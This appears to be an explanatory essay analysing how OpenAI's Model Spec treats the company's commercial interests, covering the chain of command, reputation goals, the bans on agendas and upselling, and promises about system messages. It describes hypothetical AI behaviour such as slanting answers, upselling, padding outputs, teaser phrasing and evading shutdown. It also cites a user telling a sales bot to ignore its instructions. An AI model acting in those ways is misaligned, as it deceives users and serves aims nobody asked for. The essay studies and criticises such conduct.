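# How OpenAI's Model Spec treats the company's own commercial interests

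## What is the Model Spec, and how does OpenAI make money?

The Model Spec (the Spec) is a public document in which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave. Among other things, it covers which instruction a model should follow when two conflict, which requests it should refuse, and how it should handle facts, opinions and people in distress. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. The latest edition is dated 29 October 2026.

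OpenAI also earns money from the models that the Spec describes. If someone asks ChatGPT whether a paid plan is worth the price, OpenAI gains from a yes, at least in the short run, even though the best answer for that person may be no. People in finance and medicine have long called this a conflict of interest, meaning that the adviser, or whoever controls the adviser, gains from advice that is worse for the person advised. OpenAI has addressed its conflict in the Spec, in wording that has changed over the years, and has made separate promises about the advertisements ChatGPT now carries. The effect of that wording depends on what kind of document the Spec is.

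### A target for training

The Model Spec's 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) opens with an overview for human readers, followed by instructions for the model, many of them with short sample conversations that compare a good reply with a bad one. The overview names three goals: to release models step by step in ways that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A corporate interest therefore appears near the top of the document. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay OpenAI published that March, the overview does not instruct the model directly but should help settle cases where it is unclear how a rule applies.

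People have to train a model to behave as the Spec describes, because the Spec doesn't control the model directly as code would. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explains that the company intended the first draft as guidance for researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and engineers use those judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The engineers then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the second. The Spec can give trainers a standard for choosing between, for example, a blunt answer and a flattering one.

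OpenAI said in 2024 that it would also explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec. In the March 2026 essay, it still described the Spec's main audience as human and said that different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques. How well a model follows a ban on sales talk therefore depends on how well it has been trained to do so.

The same essay contains two caveats that apply to every promise in the Spec. The first is that the text describes a target, usually behaviour zero to three months ahead of what the models currently do. OpenAI says a model may fall short because training lags behind a new edition, accidentally teaches something contrary to the Spec, or cannot cover every situation, or because the model gives the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tracks the gap with a suite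 of tests that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company repeated the warning with the October 2026 edition and said it was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles. An outsider who sees ChatGPT depart from the Spec cannot tell from the text alone whether this is a fault or a target that training has yet to reach, although newness is a weak excuse if the clause has been unchanged for a year.

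The other caveat is that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product". What a person sees in ChatGPT also depends on features such as memory, on monitoring, and on the enforcement of separate usage policies. This matters for commercial questions because plan prices, ad placement and notifications that prompt people to return to the app are all product decisions. A model could follow the Spec fully while other parts of ChatGPT were used to sell things to the user.

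The Model Spec mostly covers the model's behaviour, but it also includes some commitments about OpenAI's own conduct. One is that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment concerns OpenAI's aims in training, which nobody can determine from reading a conversation.

### The chain of command

The Spec works mostly through a ranking of instructions that OpenAI calls the chain of command. Every instruction, whether it comes from the Spec or from a message in the conversation, has one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

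| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Spec and the detailed policies it contains | No message of any kind |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, detailed policies or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI can also change system-level rules by system message |
| Developer | The business or person building on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
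| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, mostly on matters such as style | Any higher level, even by implication from the context |

A system message is an instruction that OpenAI inserts into a conversation, and the developer and user may not know about it. Text that the model merely encounters, such as a web page or a quoted email, has no authority by default, so a shop that hides "recommend our brand" in its web page should gain no advantage from it.

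One sample conversation in the 2025 edition shows a conflict between a developer's instructions and a user's request. The developer runs a shopping assistant for a store called Acme and tells the model not to mention other stores, and to steer customers who ask about them towards Acme's products without disparaging the competition. A customer then asks to buy a competitor's product. The developer outranks the user, so the model should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar products.

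The model in this example openly serves a seller's interest, and OpenAI doesn't object. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. A customer in Acme's shop presumably knows that the assistant is Acme's. ChatGPT is a harder case because people consult it as a general adviser on everything, including products that compete with OpenAI's.

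OpenAI has more than one level of authority in ChatGPT. It writes the root rules, only it can send system messages, and it sometimes acts as the developer in its own products. If OpenAI instructed the model to slant an answer in the company's favor, that instruction would outrank the user's. Only a root-level rule could prevent this, because no message, even one from OpenAI, can override a root-level rule.

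That protection is fairly recent. Until September 2025, the top level was called "platform" and had the same authority as the system level. On 12 September, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed it "root" and placed it above the system level to make clear which parts of the Spec no conversation can override. The same update added a section called "No other objectives", which contains the current rule on revenue.

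A root rule applies to every message in a conversation, but OpenAI can lower the rule's rank by publishing a new version of the Spec. It did so in October 2026 with a rule unrelated to commerce. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. He also found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects (unintended consequences of a model's actions, such as deleted files) from root to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. He regretted the change, though he passed on an AI model's assessment that it made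 no functional difference.

The new edition also asks the model to consider the company's wishes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that faithfulness involves understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want and value, and using judgement where that understanding is incomplete. Since companies normally value revenue, among other things, an instruction to understand OpenAI's wishes needs a specific rule on which of them may shape an answer.

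### Who writes and approves the Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose changes. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that many more have given input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs. "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", meaning people from several departments, gives final approval. The company does not name them or describe what happens when they disagree, except to say that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely.

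OpenAI says it involves so many departments because nobody can keep the full range of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. This also gives a say to staff who build the company's products and protect its reputation, and some of the rules they review govern how far the models may serve those same interests. That doesn't necessarily make the rules lenient, since a company lawyer may well prefer a strict ban on sales talk to a lawsuit over it. But the process OpenAI describes does not require approval from anyone without a stake in the company.

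Outsiders can advise OpenAI on the Spec through public comments. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, with some effect on the text. OpenAI conceded that these studies did not yet reflect broad opinion. In the same post, it released the Spec into the public domain, so anyone may copy or adapt it, and opened a public repository for successive versions. It also said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so readers who want to know whether a commercial clause has changed may have to check the change log or compare two versions.

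### Where the money comes from

OpenAI sells access to its models. Consumers buy subscriptions to ChatGPT, and organisations buy versions of it for their staff. Developers pay to build on the models through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the models. OpenAI also began selling advertising in early 2026.

OpenAI's revenue has shifted towards business customers. In August 2026 the company announced in its newsletter, *The Prompt*, that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue and made up over half of the total. It said it had more than 2 million business customers and, six months after the first advertisements appeared in ChatGPT, tens of thousands of advertisers. It was about to introduce advertisements in 31 more European markets. It also wrote of "a billion-plus users", the vast majority of whom may never pay for a subscription.

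These are all OpenAI's own statements. The company did not give a revenue total in the newsletter, or separate shares for subscriptions, the API and advertising. It also did not define "enterprise", so it is unclear whether a small developer's API bill counts towards the majority.

OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel. Broad access attracts many users, who make new lines of business possible. The income from these pays for computing power and research, which lead to better models that reach more people. By this account, people who never pay still have commercial value, especially to advertisers.

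OpenAI's sources of income also give it different incentives for how its models answer. Subscription income grows when the paid plan looks worth having, and advertising income grows with users' attention and purchases. Businesses are more likely to pay for reliable work from a supplier whose reputation won't embarrass them. Because most of its income comes from businesses, OpenAI may be under less pressure to make money from consumers' conversations, but some pressure remains because advertisers pay to reach users who pay no subscription fee.

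In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns part of it. Microsoft, other investors and employees own the rest.

### Three ways an answer could serve the company

The model could answer in ways that protect OpenAI's reputation. It might soften the case against the company's safety record when a user asks for it, or refuse a harmless request because the reply would look bad in a headline. The company would avoid bad press without gaining a sale, and the user may never learn what the model left out.

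The model's answers could also promote products. The model might recommend a more expensive OpenAI plan to someone who doesn't need it, or favor a product from a sponsor that pays OpenAI for access to its users. It could slant a recommendation without saying anything false, by mentioning one product early and a better one late or not at all.

Finally, an answer could keep people using the product longer. Flattery may bring people back, and so may a reply that withholds something to prompt another question. In March 2026, OpenAI addressed a mild form of this when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The company did not explain how the phrasing arose. Training that rewards the answers people respond to could produce it even if nobody intended to keep them talking.

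## What did the Spec mean by reflecting well on OpenAI, and what replaced it?

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) gives the model three objectives: to assist the developer and end user, to benefit humanity, and to "Reflect well on OpenAI: Respect social norms and applicable law."

The heading of that third objective is about reputation, while the explanation after the colon is about conduct, and an answer can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for the best case against OpenAI's decision to keep its strongest models closed. A blunt answer and a softened one are both lawful and polite, so the explanation gives no reason to prefer either, but the heading favors the softened one because it makes the company look better. Helping someone cheat on their taxes, by contrast, breaks the law even if nobody finds out, but it damages OpenAI's reputation only if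 the conversation becomes public.

OpenAI described objectives as giving only "a partial order on preferences", meaning that they rank one answer above another only in some clear-cut cases. For other cases, the draft has rules, which developers and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. If the third objective covers only norms and law, it does not rank the student's two answers, and the choice between them depends on the default on objectivity. If it also covers reputation, it ranks the softened answer higher.

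### What the 2024 draft did with it

The phrase "reflect well" appears once, in the list of objectives. OpenAI said its rules followed from the objectives but did not say which rules followed from which objectives, so any matching is inference. The legal half most obviously matches the ban on promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. The rules on creators' rights and private information protect other people and also spare OpenAI lawsuits. For social norms, the closest match is the ban on content unsuitable for a professional setting, which covered erotica, slurs and unsolicited profanity.

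One default does concern how OpenAI appears. When a user presses the model to pick a side, the model should remind them that its response doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's point of view. The reminder makes it harder to attribute the model's opinion to OpenAI, and it has no downside for the user.

No written rule or default instructs the model to praise OpenAI, defend it or hold back criticism. The default on objectivity works against favoring the company, since under it the model should give the strongest reasoning behind each significant view. The draft as a whole therefore gives little support for reading the third objective as an order to do public relations. Still, a trainer who took the heading literally could have cited it as a reason to prefer the softened answer.

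OpenAI also compared the model to a "talented, high-integrity employee" whose manager is the ChatGPT user or, for software built on the API, the developer. OpenAI has no role in this comparison, though the employee must have an employer. The nearest human case may be a staffing agency worker, who takes direction from the client but wears the agency's badge. The agency can fairly expect its workers not to break the law in the client's office, but it would wrong the client if it also expected them to promote the agency whenever someone asked for advice. By this comparison, OpenAI could reasonably ask the model to follow the explanation, but not to follow the heading literally.

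The objective probably had little effect in this form. OpenAI said at the time that it had not yet used the draft as written, though parts came from documentation it had already used in training. The draft is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI ever trained ChatGPT to protect the company's image.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi recalled praising the first version as "a solid first attempt". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called the draft's approach to contested questions "well-intentioned but crude". The commenter said that institutions "who don't want to look biased" commonly present both sides, but that this isn't good enough when the stakes are high. The commenter wanted the model to separate factual claims from value judgements instead. If that diagnosis is right, concern for reputation can shape answers even on subjects unrelated to OpenAI,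 because vague balance keeps the company out of trouble whether or not it helps the reader.

### From the model's objective to the company's goal

The edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 12 February 2025 dropped the list of objectives for the model. Its overview instead includes the goal of maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. In business, the term usually covers both permits and the acceptance a company needs from regulators, customers and the public to keep operating.

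The goal is now OpenAI's rather than the model's, and it is more defensive. An objective of reflecting well on the company could give a model a reason to make OpenAI look good whenever it could, whereas protecting the company from harm mainly gives it a reason to avoid certain answers. But OpenAI was also more open about reputation, since the new wording names reputational harm and the 2024 explanation mentioned only norms and law.

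OpenAI dropped the objective about reputation as part of a general decision that the model should have no free-standing aims, rather than as a concession about self-interest in particular. It treated the objective of benefiting humanity the same way. Under the February 2025 edition, the model should consider that goal when interpreting the Spec's principles but should never act directly to advance it unless instructed. In its March 2026 essay on its approach to the Spec, OpenAI explained that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It preferred models that follow a chain of command.

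OpenAI explicitly limited how the model may use one of the two former objectives, benefiting humanity, but wrote no matching limit for the other, the company's reputation. In September 2025, OpenAI added a general ban on additional goals, which closed most of that gap, although the ban's examples mention revenue and not reputation.

OpenAI also loosened its demands on social norms. The February 2025 edition replaced the ban on unprofessional content with a narrower restriction on erotica and gore, with exceptions for creative, scientific and other suitable contexts. OpenAI noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". The edition also has a guideline against avoiding a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, and it lists refusing to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader as a violation. OpenAI accepted some risk to its reputation by allowing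 content that could lead to bad headlines, perhaps partly because users find refusals annoying.

Both halves of the 2024 explanation are more prominent again in the October 2026 edition. According to Infobae, the change log lists new principles on following relevant social norms, and nothing in its summary ties them to the company's image. thezvi found that OpenAI had also changed its account of what root-level rules are for, which he thought was a bad change. The new account puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information. This brings the stated purpose of the root-level rules closer to the legal half of the licence to operate, but it doesn't show that OpenAI put itself first, because obeying the law also protects other people.

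### How the company's reputation can still affect an answer

The goal of protecting OpenAI's reputation can still matter when it is unclear how a rule applies, because OpenAI wants the overview to help settle such cases. OpenAI's March 2026 essay shortens the goal to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate" and doesn't mention protection from reputational harm.

A separate instruction covers ambiguity in the user's request. In February 2025 OpenAI told the model to interpret instructions using reasonable assumptions about the "implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders in a conversation". The stakeholders were developers, users, third parties and OpenAI. By October 2025 the model only had to "consider plausible implicit goals and preferences", but OpenAI was still on the list and the instruction had root authority. The October 2026 edition still asks the model to understand what OpenAI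 intends and values.

A user might ask for two paragraphs on OpenAI and copyright for a newsletter, without saying how critical they should be. The user probably wants an accurate summary. Writers who object to the use of their books would like their complaint near the top, and OpenAI would presumably like its legal defence presented sympathetically. The model may consider all of these preferences, and the overview also says that the company wants to avoid reputational harm.

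This gives OpenAI less influence than it might seem, because the instruction is about how to interpret a request. OpenAI's preferences about the newsletter are poor evidence of what the user meant. Its preferences are much better evidence when OpenAI wrote the unclear instruction, for example in a badly worded system message. A sensible reader would consider them only in such cases, but OpenAI did not write that limit down.

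The default on objectivity leaves even less room for the model to slant answers in OpenAI's favor. Under the February 2025 edition, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and only an explicit instruction can override this default. OpenAI wrote in the March 2026 essay that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Infobae reports that the October 2026 edition keeps the principle and adds that the model should not infer a preferred slant merely from what it thinks the person wants to hear. It would be strange if OpenAI's unspoken wishes could justify a slant when the user's cannot.

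The rules still leave some small choices to the model. In the newsletter, it has to decide which complaint comes first, how long the company's reply should be, and whether to add that the courts have yet to decide. Nobody can measure proportion precisely enough to say that one extra sentence in the company's defence breaks the rule, so concern for the company's reputation could slightly influence these choices without clearly violating it.

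The objective may also influence the model through the people who train it. Even with the objective removed from the model's instructions, people who prepare training examples or grade answers can read in the overview that the company wants to avoid reputational harm. If they regularly preferred the more guarded of two answers about OpenAI, the model would learn to be guarded without considering the company's reputation, and an inspection of its reasoning might find no sign of that concern. The Spec contains no evidence that this happens.

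### When a user asks for criticism of OpenAI

The clearest protection against such a tilt is a sample conversation from February 2025. A user asks for a critique of OpenAI "for not open sourcing all its models". In the approved answer, the model says that OpenAI was founded to advance AI for everyone's benefit and accuses it of becoming increasingly proprietary, citing GPT-3 from 2020 and later models. In the answer marked as a violation, the model says that it "cannot criticize the company that created me".

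The May 2024 draft has no example with this title. The most similar examples in it are about arguing for or against a side and about defending a violent extremist. OpenAI therefore added the example in the same edition in which it dropped the objective of reflecting well on the company, and the example contradicts the most self-serving reading of that objective.

OpenAI says the refusal is a violation because it conflicts with the chain of command. The user gave a legitimate instruction and nothing of higher rank forbade it, so the model should have followed it. A higher-ranking instruction could therefore forbid the critique. Because the example belongs to a user-level section, a business that builds on OpenAI's models could tell its assistant never to criticise OpenAI. In a comment on a neighbouring example, OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has replaced the default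 stance, though it adds that its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

OpenAI has promised not to use its own rank in this way in ChatGPT. The October 2025 edition contains "red-line principles", which guide the company's policies as well as the model's behaviour. Under one of them, customisation in consumer products should never override any principle above guideline level, except for legal compliance. The March 2026 essay says more directly that OpenAI will never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. thezvi found the red-line principles unchanged in October 2026. The promise matters because objectivity is only a user-level default, which a system message outranks.

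The example is an easy test of candour, though. The complaint is familiar, the user explicitly asks for criticism, and only a flat refusal would be wrong. The approved answer stops before giving any reasons for the criticism, so it doesn't show how severe a critique should be. A model that always agreed to criticise OpenAI but did so feebly would seem to pass. thezvi complained that many new examples in the October 2026 edition have "overdetermined answers" and teach little about difficult cases, and this older example has the same weakness. A harder example would have a user ask whether to trust OpenAI with their medical records, without requesting a critique. A candid answer might then lose the company a customer.

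### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, addresses the conflict more directly in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its own behaviour could do to the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of "deontological principles", meaning rules about which actions are right or wrong, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

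One advantage of Anthropic's approach is that it states the interest and its limit together, in a text addressed to the model. If a user asks which company's model to buy, Claude has a clear reason to disregard the sale Anthropic might lose. The risk is that Claude has to consider its maker's reputation at all. Accurate criticism can also damage Anthropic, so Claude must distinguish between harm from its own misconduct and harm from a true and relevant answer. A model that drew this line badly could soften its criticism of Anthropic and mistake that for following the constitution.

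OpenAI's approach makes the worst behaviour easier to spot, because anyone can ask ChatGPT to criticise OpenAI and, if it refuses out of loyalty, point to an example in the Spec where such a refusal is labelled wrong. The model also has no direct instruction to weigh the company's reputation. But OpenAI put the goal of avoiding reputational harm in the overview, and the limits on that goal in the objectivity default, the ban on additional goals and the red-line principles. A reader has to combine these to work out that the company's preferences should not slant an answer. OpenAI could fix this by writing, next to the instruction about stakeholders, that its own preferences carry no special weight in the information or advice ChatGPT gives. It would give up little, since it has already promised not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

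## What do the bans on agendas and upselling forbid, and what do they leave open?

OpenAI limits commercial self-interest in the model's answers mainly through two clauses of the Spec. "Don't have an agenda" restricts how the model may influence people, and "No other objectives" restricts which aims it may have. Both concern aims the model brings to a conversation on its own. It is much less clear that either applies when OpenAI or a developer tells the model to sell something.

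### The ban on an agenda

"Don't have an agenda" forbids the model from steering a user towards its own ends, whether by manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The May 2024 draft had no such clause. The closest default behaviours that *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists from that draft are "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The second does little for people who are still undecided, as people asking what to buy usually are.

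OpenAI added the agenda clause in February 2025, when its system messages had the same authority as its highest rules. As thezvi wrote in his post on that edition, "whoever is at platform level can change the other rules." The clause could restrain the model, but not an OpenAI employee writing a system message. OpenAI partly fixed this in September 2025 by creating the root level, which system messages cannot override. The October 2025 edition repeats the core of the ban in a root-level section called "Assume best intentions", which forbids the model from pursuing "its own agenda beyond helping the user". A system message can no longer permit the model to have its own agenda, but it can still give the model someone else's agenda.

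The list of methods matters because a model can usually steer customers without lying. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to cancel their subscription, and it describes four features they would lose but doesn't mention that they have only ever used one. Every sentence would be true, but the answer would still break the clause if the omission served an aim of the model's own. That is hard to judge from a single answer, because every answer leaves something out, and the model may have lacked the information or kept the answer short. It would be stronger evidence if the model often left out reasons to cancel but never reasons to stay, since that pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance.

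### The ban on revenue as a goal

"No other objectives" dates from 12 September 2025 and has root authority. Its basic rule limits the model to goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it and from the edition of the Spec it was trained on. The model must ignore earlier, later and alternative editions. If OpenAI weakened the ban in a new edition, a model trained on the old one should therefore keep to the old ban until OpenAI retrained or replaced the model. The model should also ignore a doctored Spec that a user pastes into the chat.

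The Model Spec says the model must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue" any additional goal. Its commercial example is "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". Upselling means steering a customer towards a more expensive product or plan. The other examples include evading shutdown, accumulating computing power, and enforcing law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

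OpenAI worries about sales talk for the same reason it worries about a model evading shutdown, because the model would be working towards something nobody in the conversation asked for. A model that cared about OpenAI's income would have a reason to play down a fault that might prompt a refund, or to look for problems with a free alternative. A user who saw only the model's answers would struggle to tell that it had this motive.

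The ban also covers revenue for other language model providers. One reason may be that OpenAI has released the Spec for anyone to adopt, and the wording would also apply to the model of a company that adopted it. The list of banned goals doesn't include revenue for retailers, advertisers or business partners who pay OpenAI. The general ban still covers promoting them, because the list only gives examples. A model that promoted one brand of kettle without being instructed to would be pursuing an additional goal.

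The one exception is that the model may consider revenue and the other listed factors where doing so is "strictly instrumental to following the chain of command". Suppose a user sells courses about ChatGPT and asks for an email persuading customers to buy a ChatGPT subscription first. The email may bring OpenAI money, but the model writes it because the user asked. Without the exception, the model might have to refuse ordinary marketing work. OpenAI's own place in the chain of command complicates this exception.

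### The free-plan example

OpenAI illustrates the ban with a user on ChatGPT's free plan who is curious about upgrading. The user mostly needs quick coding hints and help polishing emails, and says money is tight. In the approved answer, the model offers a summary of both options but says the free plan may still serve the user well, especially if they aren't running into usage limits. In the answer marked as a violation, the model says they should "definitely upgrade" because the paid ChatGPT Plus plan has powerful features and will give much better results.

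The Model Spec labels the bad answer an upsell that "might not be in the user's best interest". The word "might" makes the rule stricter than a ban on bad advice, because it is wrong for the model to push an upgrade without good grounds even if the upgrade turns out well for the user.

According to a note after the example, the model can present objective pros and cons of different plans, or recommend a paid one as the best fit for someone's needs. But because of "the potential conflict of interest", it should not steer people towards paid options "unless doing so clearly aligns with the user's explicit goals and circumstances". The model therefore needs clear evidence that a paid plan suits the user before recommending it. If a novelist says that she keeps hitting the limit halfway through a chapter and can afford to pay, the model may recommend the paid plan. If she says only that she writes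 novels, it should lay out the options or ask how much she uses ChatGPT. This caution loses OpenAI some sales in doubtful cases, including a few where the customer would have been happy with the paid plan.

The example is easy because modest needs and a shortage of money both point to the free plan. A harder case would be a user with plenty of money for whom a competitor's free product is better than either ChatGPT plan. The approved answer compares only OpenAI's own plans, which is natural when the question is about upgrading, but an adviser with no stake might mention the competitor. The note doesn't require that, so the model would have to infer it from the default on objectivity.

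The approved answer also claims that "many users in similar situations" get a lot of value without upgrading, though nothing in the conversation supports this. The claim does no harm here because it works against OpenAI's interest. But sellers routinely cite satisfied customers to encourage a purchase, and a model could learn the habit from either use.

Honest advice about plans depends on what OpenAI puts in them. The approved answer depends partly on usage limits, which OpenAI sets. When GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, reached ChatGPT in July 2026, it was available on eligible paid plans but not on the free one. An honest assistant would have told someone who needed that model for difficult work that they had to pay. Charging more for a better product is ordinary business, and the ban doesn't address it. But by choosing what each plan includes, OpenAI can increase the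 number of honest recommendations to upgrade without changing how the model behaves.

A model could also earn OpenAI more without upselling, by giving longer answers. Developers pay for the API by the token, a unit of text such as a word or part of one. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, gives a price of $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026. If its answers ran 200 tokens longer than necessary, a developer serving ten million of them would pay an extra $10,000. This padding would break the ban on pursuing revenue only if the model did it to raise OpenAI's income. The October 2025 edition does mention that generating tokens can take a user's time and money, in the root-level rule on controlling side effects, which OpenAI moved down to user level a year later.

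### A promise about training

In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI says that the "No other objectives" section commits the company, rather than the model, to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. It says this commitment also rules out optimising for "non-beneficial time-on-site", meaning time people spend in the product without gaining from it. The October 2025 text of the section contains no such commitment and does not mention time on site.

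OpenAI's release notes list only one new edition between the October 2025 edition and the essay, dated 18 December 2025. Unless the notes omit an edition, that one introduced both the promise and an explicit pledge about system messages and objectivity that the essay attributes to the red-line principles. OpenAI presented the edition as an update about teenagers, with "minor edits and clarifications" elsewhere, so it would have classed two of its most important commercial commitments as minor edits.

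| Edition | What changed for OpenAI's commercial interests |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | The draft has defaults on objectivity and on not changing people's minds, but no ban on agendas or upselling |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI adds "Don't have an agenda" |
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI adds "No other objectives" and creates the root level |
| 27 October 2025 | The text bans revenue and upselling as goals; it has no pledge yet on time on site, or on system messages and objectivity |
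| 18 December 2025 | Probable date of both pledges |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces no commercial change |
| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI reorganises the Spec around five values and announces no commercial change; the red-line principles stay the same |

The last two announcements are weaker evidence than they look because neither specifies every change. In August 2026 OpenAI also made "a few other small changes and copy edits", and in October, according to Releasebot, it adjusted some unnamed behavioural defaults. If a promise about revenue could enter the Spec as a minor edit, so could a change to that promise. Releasebot's list runs to mid-November 2026 and has no later edition.

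OpenAI distinguishes these commitments from the rest of the Spec, saying they go "beyond directly measurable model behavior to training intent and deployment constraints". The difference affects what would count as a breach. If ChatGPT tells a user with little money to upgrade, the user can take a screenshot and compare it with the example. But OpenAI could also have two candidate models that both give reasonable advice, and pick the one whose users buy more subscriptions. That model would have no goal of raising revenue, and the evidence of a breach would be in OpenAI's records of why it chose that model.

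OpenAI's ban on optimising for revenue is unqualified, but its ban on optimising for time on site covers only "non-beneficial" time. That presumably rules out an hour of idle flattery but not an hour of Spanish practice. The essay gives no test for the cases in between, so OpenAI has to decide which hours count as beneficial. The promise is also about intentions, so if OpenAI trained on users' approval for good reasons and the model learned to keep people talking, the company could truthfully say that it never meant this to happen.

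### When the sales pitch is an instruction

In the Acme example, a shop tells its assistant to "steer the conversation to Acme's products" when customers ask about competitors, and the model should comply. In the note on ChatGPT plans, OpenAI tells the model to avoid the same activity, "steering users toward paid options". OpenAI permits steering in the shop because the developer's instruction makes it a legitimate goal.

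The model also protects a seller's interests against the customer. In another example, a developer has set up a bot to sell cars from a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The model should refuse. A model that gave stock away to whoever asked would be useless for commerce. The model can therefore act as a loyal salesperson, which the bans on agendas and upselling were never meant to prevent.

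Objectivity is only a user-level default, so a developer can explicitly replace it with a sales pitch. Acme's assistant does not disparage other stores, but Acme chose that rule and OpenAI did not require it. The March 2026 essay treats truthfulness as a user-level default too. A shop that told its assistant to lie about a competitor's prices would therefore be more likely to violate OpenAI's usage policies or consumer law than either of the two bans. OpenAI does let the model push back politely, as a conscientious employee might, against requests that go against the user's interests. This helps less when the request is in a developer's message, because the developer isn't in the conversation to reconsider.

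OpenAI acknowledges in its definitions that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals". Acme's customers can guess this, but someone using a budgeting app with no obvious connection to a bank may not know that its developer told the model to favor that bank's credit card.

The same question is harder when OpenAI gives the instruction. Suppose OpenAI used ChatGPT's system message to tell the model to recommend the Plus plan whenever a user mentions work. Read literally, "No other objectives" might allow this, because the ban covers additional goals and a goal set by a system message is not additional. Selling the plan would be instrumental to following an instruction, which the exception allows. The other items on the list give this reading some support, since a model might evade shutdown or engage in whistleblowing without being told to.

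The reasons to think the ban still applies are stronger. It has root authority, so no message can override it, and it explicitly covers upselling for OpenAI. The October 2025 edition also tells the model to disregard an instruction that conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher one. The note on paid plans shows that intent by referring to a conflict of interest. The interest is OpenAI's, since a model gains nothing from a subscription. The ban would do little to protect users from that conflict if OpenAI could lift it with one line of text.

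Under the stricter reading, a phone company that bundles ChatGPT subscriptions with its contracts could not have its own AI shop assistant promote them, although the assistant could promote everything else the company sells. OpenAI may not have intended that. The section's one example doesn't settle the question because it contains no system or developer message. An example with a system message asking for an upsell would settle it.

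### The promises that cover ChatGPT

OpenAI's red-line principles narrow the gap. In one that applies wherever people use its models, OpenAI says it will not allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. A secret instruction to push a product on hundreds of millions of people could fall under this principle. But OpenAI doesn't define manipulation there, and the neighbouring principles cover matters such as weapons, mass surveillance and participation in civic life, so applying this one to a slanted product recommendation would be a stretch.

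OpenAI's principles for its first-party products, the ones it offers directly to consumers, are more useful. The principle on customization already seems to forbid OpenAI from customizing ChatGPT to favor its own products, because objectivity ranks one step above guidelines. A later pledge makes this explicit for system messages, which only OpenAI controls.

Under another of these principles, OpenAI commits to "further transparency" when it adapts the model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. A standing instruction to favour one supplier would surely be significant to that supplier's competitors. But OpenAI emphasises cases that could affect people's fundamental human rights, which shopping advice seldom affects.

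The wording leaves some cases unclear. The pledge refers to system messages, but OpenAI sometimes acts as the developer in its own products and could put the same instruction in a developer message. The principle on customisation should cover that case. Read literally, it would also stop users from asking ChatGPT for a one-sided essay, which the chain of command allows, so it presumably restricts OpenAI's customisation and not the user's. Its effect on custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can build within OpenAI's own product, is less clear. If Acme built one, it would be acting as a developer, and the model normally follows a developer's sales instructions, but the custom GPT would be inside a product where customisation must not override objectivity.

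The pledge also covers only what OpenAI does intentionally. That is fair to OpenAI if it writes a clumsy system message, but it makes a breach harder to prove. For example, an instruction to "describe our products positively" could be a deliberate slant or a careless attempt at a friendly tone.

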